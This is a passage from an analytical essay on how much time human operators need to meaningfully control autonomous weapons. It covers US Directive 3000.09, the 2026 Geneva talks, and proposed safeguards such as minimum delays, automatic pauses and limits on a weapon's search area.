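Two seconds may be enough for the final decision, however, if the operator has watched the target for an hour and is waiting for a child to leave the street. The pilot Horowitz and Scharre describe may likewise know from the briefing where enemy aircraft will be. The relevant time is how long the operator spends judging the target, and that judgment can begin long before the software displays a prompt.

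The minimum time also depends on what the operator has to judge. An experienced operator may recognise a missile's flight path almost at once, but will probably need time to decide whether killing a fighter justifies the risk to a family next door.

### Deciding in advance

Militaries can reply that they exercise control before the engagement by choosing the target type, place, duration and rules. In June 2013 a British minister told Parliament that some defensive systems had an automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting its parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that such limits can preserve clear responsibility and control even for weapons that nobody supervises after launch.

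In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) write that control in advance leaves time to think but relies on older and less complete information, while control in real time can use all the latest information but may leave no time to think about it. They recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

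Examples from van Diggelen and colleagues show how much an advance decision can leave open. A torpedo fired at a chosen ship carries out a decision its crew has already made. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship leaves open which ship will set it off, and when. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat also leaves open what counts as a threat. At some point the machine is interpreting the decision as well as carrying it out, and van Diggelen and colleagues concede that nobody can define that boundary exactly.

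Devitt proposes a procedure for making such decisions well. In medicine, people can write an advance care directive stating which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. Similarly, commanders would write an "advance control directive" for a weapon that will act too fast for them to follow. Before writing it, they would work with the system in training, trials and simulations. A fast system would be slowed down so that people could examine each decision, and a slow one, such as an underwater surveillance vehicle, would be sped up. The directive would record what the system may do and who is accountable for it.

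Such rehearsal could be an improvement for a ship's gun. A crew that replays a hundred simulated raids in slow motion might discover that the gun would fire at a jet returning from a certain direction, and change the rule before anyone is in danger. But they would find the problem only if somebody included such a jet in the simulation. The Gettysburg's crew might not have thought to include one, because they believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

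The medical analogy also has limits. Unlike patients, who decide about their own bodies, commanders decide about other people's lives. And a doctor who reads a directive can notice that the patient probably did not have this situation in mind, while a weapon may apply the rule anyway.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea of control with command, because they think control assumes simple machines and micromanagement. In the Australian doctrine they use, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is the narrower task of directing how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues suggest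 that people could command capable machines similarly.

Mission command would solve the problem of time if machines could recognise, as good subordinates do, when an order no longer serves its purpose. A lieutenant with orders to destroy enemy radars may find one beside a school and realise that the commander would not want it attacked now. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Until machines can make judgements like the lieutenant's, commanders need to give them narrower limits.

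Article 36 also objects that if one decision covers everything a swarm attacks over several days, the "individual attack" has become a campaign, and the requirement to judge each attack means very little. The 2016 paper notes that the laws of war require the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target and to be able to cancel or suspend the attack. It concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. This is one interpretation of the law, and Horowitz and Scharre describe a rival view that meaningful human control adds nothing to existing rules and only helps militaries design weapons that comply with them.

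### Comparing machines with real people

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller rejects meaningful human control as a standard. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does not act out of fear or anger, whereas real soldiers have biases, get tired and make worse decisions under stress. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the laws of war better than people do. He also denies that such a weapon "decides" to kill anyone, since it carries out targeting rules that people chose. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people vouch for the weapon instead of controlling each attack.

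Heller and Sharkey rely on much the same psychology but draw opposite conclusions. Sharkey wants to give people more time because people judge poorly when hurried, while Heller wants to rely less on human judgment. Which of them is right in a particular case depends partly on whether more time is available.

A hurried supervisor can even make things worse. Suppose a gun is about to fire at 1,000 objects, of which 990 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. A supervisor with very little time stops 30% of the wrong shots, but also 5% of the right ones. This saves three aircraft and lets about 50 missiles through. With enough time, the same supervisor stops 80% of the wrong shots and 1% of the right ones, which saves eight aircraft and lets about 10 missiles through. (These rates are invented too.) A captain might reasonably prefer having no veto to having a hurried one. If the 1,000 objects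 were suspected fighters in a town, the hurried veto could be worthwhile, because sparing 50 real fighters for a day usually does much less harm than letting 50 missiles through.

The accidents support both sides, because the Vincennes crew misread correct data, while the Patriot system misidentified the British jet. Heller's prediction about future weapons may come true, but testing it requires error rates for the machine alone, the person alone and the two together, under realistic conditions. Nobody has published these rates for weapons in combat.

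### How the machine changes the judgment

Replies that rely on good decisions beforehand assume that commanders understand the weapon and can think independently about its use. Schwarz doubts this in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She argues that a system that finds targets and proposes actions also shapes what its users notice and consider normal, so weapons are not neutral tools that people simply direct.

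Schwarz describes three limits on the operator: people tend to accept a computer's answer, they often cannot know how learning software reached it, and the system may act before they can think. She cites the Phalanx gun and the SeaRAM missile system, which complete their task within seconds. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might not know when to turn off a fast machine until it was too late. An operator who has a switch also needs the information to use it in time.

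The limits do not apply equally to every weapon. The Phalanx is very fast, but it follows a few simple rules that a crew can learn. A slow drone that has learned to recognise fuel tanks may leave plenty of time and still be hard to understand. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that researchers deliberately trained on biased pictures to demonstrate the problem. It distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A commander who approved a weapon with such a flaw could deliberate for a week and still be wrong about what it would attack. Software updates make this worse because they can change the system's behaviour after the operator has learned it.

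She also fears that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them. This is plausible, since pilots and other operators lose manual skills they don't practise, but her argument is philosophical and she offers no measurements of soldiers' moral judgment.

Bode and Watts make a similar argument from the history of air defence. Militaries added automation step by step, and crews went from controlling engagements to supervising them passively. Nobody formally decided that a few seconds of supervision were enough. Decades of use made this reduced role seem normal. Bode and Watts say that operators are unintentionally "set up to fail".

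If Bode and Watts are right, Horowitz and Scharre's test is much weaker. A weapon may have caused little controversy because people controlled it well, or because few outsiders knew how little its crew could do. Long use shows that militaries have accepted a weapon, but not whether they should have. But the cases Bode and Watts detail are all failures, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate either.

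Under this test for meaningful human control, an operator must understand the situation, how the system selects targets, and its known weaknesses. The operator must also be able to question the system's choice instead of trusting it too much, and to abort the attack. These conditions must hold at the moment of use, so good design and careful planning cannot make up for their absence. A gun that fires within six seconds would probably fail this test against a supersonic missile. Taken strictly, the test would require a ship's captain either to give up the gun's automatic mode or to admit to using a weapon without meaningful control. Admitting this is more honest than calling the supervisor's veto control, and the captain could still defend using the weapon as necessary to save the crew.

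### When software only advises

Amoroso and colleagues extend the demand for meaningful control to decision-support systems, which leave the final decision to people. They argue that people must be able to check whether the software's conclusions are true, consider its recommendations properly, foresee the effects of acting on them and filter out bad advice. The person who approves a strike should be a fail-safe against the software's errors, which requires time to look for them.

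They distinguish inherent shortages of time, as with a nuclear missile that arrives within half an hour, from shortages that an organisation creates. Their example of the second kind is the reported Israeli use of AI to find targets in Gaza. An anonymous source told +972 Magazine that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Time spent checking doubts would lower a reviewer's count, even if the target would still be there tomorrow.

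Fear of blame can also lead operators to accept a system's advice. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that operators who override a system may be blamed personally if this goes wrong, whereas those who accept bad advice can blame the system. More time might therefore change little unless operators also know that rejecting a target will not damage their careers.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack, but this depends on whether the testimony, which the Israeli military disputes, is accurate. The distinction between the two kinds of time shortage is useful either way. A targeting office that allows 20 seconds for a decision needs to explain why it cannot allow 20 minutes, whereas a navy can defend a six-second decision because the incoming missile leaves no more time.

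### Who is responsible when the supervisor had no time

In the invented example at the start, the operator needed 22 seconds to abort an interceptor that would hit a friendly aircraft in 20. By the usual standards of moral responsibility, the operator is not to blame for the loss. Devitt summarises the conditions for responsibility as freedom to decide, knowledge, the capability to make the decision and the ability to foresee its consequences. The operator lacked the capability, even if their job description called for supervision.

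An investigator would have to ask how long a competent operator would have needed, as well as how long this one took. If most trained operators would have needed 12 seconds and this one was looking at a phone, the operator shares the blame. The operator may also be responsible for an earlier failure, such as not reporting a faulty identification system.

Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving a person a task that the design makes impossible. They use the idea of a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human supervisor absorbs the blame for a fault in a system they never really controlled.

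If the supervisor is not responsible, the people who had time to think might be. The captain chose to switch the system on, officers set its rules and decided how many people would supervise it, and engineers decided how long it would wait before firing. Each of them may be responsible for a risk they could have foreseen. But they often made these decisions without knowing which aircraft would appear, and by the time anyone saw the aircraft, it was too late to think.

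Several people contributed to the launch that shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003, but it is not clear from the public account that any of them decided to fire at that moment. The tracing condition would require at least one of them to have understood that, in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers would set off a shot.

Critics of autonomous weapons call the resulting problem an "accountability gap". Heller thinks they exaggerate it and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. He has a point, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a human pilot who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank may not have committed one either. The state can still be responsible and owe compensation in both cases.

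Even if nobody goes to prison, investigators can ask a pilot who mistook a bus for a tank what caused the error, and use the answer to train other pilots. A supervisor who had no time to intervene can only tell them that the weapon had already fired. If the inquiry stops there and blames the supervisor, the people who chose the six-second limit have little reason to change it.

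## Rules and designs meant to keep time for human judgment

In the United States, the engineers and officers who decide how long a weapon waits before it fires must follow rules that require human judgment but set no minimum time for it. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on any.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each engagement must stay within the time and area the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't keep to these limits must end the engagement or prompt the operator for more input. A weapon's controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand,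 show the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions off.

None of these requirements includes a number. An "appropriate" level of judgment could mean studying a house for an hour before a strike, or deciding to switch on a ship's gun. A commander who intends a two-hour search of a wide area satisfies the rule on time and area by ordering that search.

The strictest control requires two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Supervised defences are exempt from this review if they protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only equipment, not people. Exempt systems must still allow appropriate human judgment. The Department of Defense can also waive the review in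 cases of urgent military need.

The exemption makes sense because waiting is most dangerous for these defences. But under it, the weapons that leave a supervisor the least time can go without the most senior check on whether that time is enough.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it allows such weapons under the conditions above. Yet a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This is consistent with the directive only if "in the loop" includes people who only switch a weapon on or watch it.

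### The 2026 memorandum and the new targeting doctrine

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered yearly reviews, which put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the policy in force. The Pentagon may have finished the update later or without publishing it.

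The memorandum could make the update more or less protective of time for human judgment. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official might see a minimum decision time as such a barrier. But it also requires systems that people can control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition would be a good reason to check whether operators have time to act.

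Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse the risks, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate defence bill would have partly done this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill repeats the directive's phrase without defining it, so it would not settle how much time a person needs.

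In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which describes how American forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the revision, but Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

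The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This could be true of current AI tools, since the chapter is about the future. The statement is harder to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, which selects and strikes targets by itself, unless the Pentagon does not count the gun's simple rules as AI. Neither the doctrine's warnings, as Bloomberg reports them, nor the Pentagon's statement sets a minimum time for human judgment.

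### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do about lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the parties to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS repeated in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Russia also rejected the word "negotiate".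 The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. According to A News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

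The consensus rule applies to the instrument's content as well as its legal force. A single state could block a fixed time for human intervention, so the instrument seems more likely to refer generally to human control than to specify a time.

### What a safeguard can change

Proposed safeguards differ in whether they lengthen the available time, shorten the time to awareness or move the decision to a calmer moment before the engagement.

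| Proposal | Lengthens available time? | Shortens time to awareness? | Moves the decision earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | By about five seconds | No | No |
| Limits on area, duration and targets | No | No | Yes |
| Automatic pauses | For later shots | No | No |
| Weaker automatic replies | Before an exchange grows | No | Partly |
| Keeping forces apart | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hotlines | No | For leaders | No |
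| Better alerts and training | No | Yes | Partly |

### The five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would not apply to active protection systems, guns that shoot down rockets and mortar bombs, or other time-critical defences. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. They could also require a longer delay, for example where many civilians are present.

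The rule's effect depends on what happens when the five seconds end. ARI writes that the rule would restrict fully autonomous functions to semi-autonomous ones, which suggests that the weapon would keep waiting for approval. In that case, the five seconds would prevent reflexive approvals without rushing a slow operator. If the weapon instead fires unless someone objects, the operator has only five seconds to veto, which the driving experiments suggest is tight even for a simple choice.

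Congress would also have to say how to count the seconds when several recommendations arrive together. If thirty arrive at once, each with a five-second wait, and the waits all run at the same time, one operator gets a sixth of a second for each. If the waits run one after another, the operator gets five seconds per target, but the last attack has to wait two and a half minutes.

For planned strikes, the delay is small. According to NOTUS, American forces carried out 1,000 attacks with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. Five seconds of review for each attack would total about 83 minutes, which several reviewers could share. But the benefit may also be small, since the 20-second reviews that an Israeli officer described for Lavender would have easily passed ARI's test.

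More seriously, the machine's own classification may decide whether the exemption applies. The Patriot system misclassified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in 2003, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook two American jets for cruise missiles. If the rule exempts defence against incoming missiles, it would probably not have given either crew five seconds, because both thought they were facing missiles.

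ARI uses the Tornado shootdown to show how little time operators get, saying the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. But if the British inquiry is right that the crew had about a minute to decide, they had about twelve times ARI's five-second minimum and still shot down the jet. ARI does not claim that five seconds would have saved the jet, and it accepts that operators also need training and displays that show the basis for a recommendation. The rule is probably most useful for preventing careless approvals of strikes that could easily have waited.

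### Limits on area, duration and target type

If a weapon will act too fast or too far away for anyone to supervise it, a commander can still limit where and how long it searches, and for which targets. Setting these limits in advance lets the commander decide while there is time to think. Limiting the search area and duration also reduces the chance that something unexpected enters the area after the decision.

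In the earlier example, a munition that searches 400 square kilometres for two hours is almost certain to encounter an unexpected object. To reduce that chance to 10%, the commander could limit the search to about a minute and a half over the whole area, or to half an hour over 21 square kilometres.

With tight limits, the munition may find nothing. If the enemy radar could be anywhere in the 400 square kilometres, it has only about a 5% chance of being in the smaller area. Tight limits therefore suit a commander who has good information about where the target is, though a remotely guided weapon might then work as well. The limits are most valuable where jamming makes the link to a guided weapon unreliable.

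Limits on target type depend on people choosing the permitted types well and on software recognising them. Limiting a weapon to fuel tanks would not have protected the three people at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people is easier to state but has the same weakness, because a weapon aimed at vehicles can kill the people inside or nearby.

The directive already requires weapons to operate within the time and area the commander intended. A stricter version could set a maximum search time for each type of weapon, or require a new decision once the information behind the first one reaches a certain age. The main objection is that no single limit suits both an empty sea and a city. Setting different limits for different places would address this, but it would complicate the rule and give commanders more room for interpretation.

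### Automatic pauses

A weapon could stop after a set number of shots, or when its sensors disagree, and resume only when a person allows it. This would work like the five-second pause in futures trading during the 2010 flash crash. A pause gives people more time to prevent the next shot, though it doesn't help anyone already hit.

The air-defence battery in the invented example launches an interceptor every ten seconds, so three have left by the time a stop order takes effect after 22 seconds. If the battery paused after the first launch until the operator confirmed the threat, only one would have left.

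If the threat is real, the same pause delays the later launches by 12 seconds. There is enough time for this against the slower missile in the earlier calculation, which left a person 66 seconds to approve a single shot. The faster missile left only 14 seconds, so the pause would use almost all of that time, and a crew that also wanted time for a second shot could not pause at all.

A pause that starts only when the evidence conflicts would interrupt defensive fire less often. For instance, the battery could keep firing at objects that two independent sensors identify as missiles and stop if one of them reports an aircraft. But an enemy who learns what triggers the pause can try to cause it with decoys. The pause also wouldn't start if both sensors made the same mistake.

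In a strike campaign, by contrast, software that has recommended 50 vehicles as targets in an hour, when analysts expected ten, could stop until someone finds out why. The delay does little harm unless the vehicles are about to attack or escape.

### Holding fire and replying more weakly

Rules for automatic responses can keep an exchange of fire from growing while people work out what is happening. The simplest rule lets a weapon defend itself against incoming missiles but not attack whoever launched them. A less strict rule allows a counterattack, but only one weaker than the attack that prompted it.

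One side can make such an exchange die out even if the enemy escalates, because the outcome depends on the combined effect of both sides' replies. If the enemy's software answers each attack with one 20% stronger, the exchange still shrinks as long as the first side's replies are less than 83% as strong as the attacks they answer (1.2 × 0.83 is just under 1). If the first side's sensors overestimate each attack by 10%, it has to aim for less than 76%.

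The limit needs to cover only the replies that the machine makes by itself. Once a commander understands the attack, he or she can order a stronger response. Until then, an enemy who attacks on purpose gains from facing weak replies. The damage done in that time could be small for a force with many dispersed drones, but decisive for one that could lose most of its weapons in the first minute.

### Distance, hotlines and incident agreements

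Two forces that keep their weapons farther apart have longer to respond. The distance they need is

distance = speed of the weapon × time to intervention

The drone-swarm operator in the earlier estimate could need up to 250 seconds. To give that operator enough time to stop a mistaken attack, drones flying at 50 metres per second would have to stay 12.5 km away, and missiles flying at 1,000 metres per second would have to stay 250 km away. An agreement on separation is therefore realistic for slow drones along a border, but probably not for fast missiles in a narrow sea, where the distance between coasts is fixed. It also requires both sides to give up positions they may want to hold.

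The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. A similar agreement between rivals today could require advance notice of drone exercises or define signals showing that a drone will not attack.

A hotline helps later in a crisis, because a government can say that a shot was a mistake only after learning that it was one, which took between 4 and 32 minutes in the earlier estimate of a border clash. By then it would be too late to stop software that replies every two seconds. But the call can save the other government much of the time it would need to understand the event for itself, and it might prevent the retaliation that leaders order afterwards.

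If a government calls to say that its weapon attacked by accident, the other side may not believe it, since a government that had attacked deliberately could say the same. Sharing the weapon's log might help, though it could reveal how the weapon works. Messages must also reach the people monitoring for attacks. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice did not reach Russian radar operators.

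### Alerts, training and tests of the whole delay

Better alerts and training shorten the time to awareness without making the weapon wait. Giving the operator information before the alarm, such as which friendly aircraft are due back, probably helps most, and a louder alarm cannot replace that information.

Software could also check a target before anyone has to approve it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times reports that American military investigators said US forces had probably fired it, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by September. The school had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016, and the school had its own website.

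If outdated information caused the strike, as some reports suggest, the military had years to correct it. Targeting experts told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV published, that software could compare targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A flag raised the day before a strike would give a reviewer far more time than any pause at the moment of firing. This check would work only if false alarms were rare enough for reviewers to keep taking the flags seriously.

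The directive requires realistic testing and trained operators, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how long those operators take to stop a mistaken attack. At the September hearing on military AI, the researcher Anna Mysyshyn urged tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system. A military could require its exercises to include unannounced mistakes and a record of how often crews stop them in time.

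Tests that plant mistakes to see whether crews stop them need many repetitions. If crews stop every mistake in 300 independent trials, the military can be about 95% confident that they would fail less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. Thirty successful trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. Crews who expect a planted mistake will also do better than crews who don't, so the tests would have to run inside ordinary exercises over months. This would be expensive, but the military would learn which weapons have supervisors who can't reliably stop their mistakes.

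Reports from real operations would also help show how well supervision works, but they would have to include mistakes that operators caught as well as those they missed. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties also state whether AI was involved.

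The Pentagon may lack the staff to carry out its own AI guidelines. A congressional watchdog surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

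### Does the slower side lose?

All proposals that make a weapon wait face the objection that an enemy who doesn't wait will win. ARI accepts that its proposed five-second delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed, but points out that American systems already work with other delays.

The size of the disadvantage depends on how long the wait is compared with the flight time of the enemy's weapons. If two swarms are one second's flight apart, a side that waits five seconds may lose its drones before they can respond. If the enemy's missile takes two minutes to arrive, the same wait leaves 115 seconds. If the target is a warehouse, no incoming shot limits the time to decide, although a long delay could still slow the campaign.

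The objection is also strong where communications fail. A drone that needs approval for each attack becomes useless when jamming cuts its link, and Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the best operational case for autonomy. It adds that mistakes are also most dangerous in these conditions, because nobody can recall the weapon. Limits on area, duration and target type suit these conditions better than a minimum wait, since they don't need a link.

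Speed is less of an advantage when it causes mistakes, so counting only the number of attacks can make a faster army look much better than it is. Suppose one army attacks 100 targets a day and 10% are wrong, while another takes longer to review them, attacks 90 and gets 2% wrong. The first hits 90 correct targets and the second about 88, but the first makes ten wrong strikes and the second about two. These figures are invented, and a review that catches few errors would not justify the delay.

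An army can also lose the use of weapons or bases after a mistake. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the batteries lost their authority to fire. Gallego warns that allies could restrict American access to bases or airspace after an incident, and that this gives an enemy a reason to provoke one.

An agreement that made both sides wait would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, but it would be hard to verify. An inspector can count drones or measure their distance from a border, but would need access to secret military code to check whether the drones' software waits five seconds. The owner could also change the code after the inspector left.
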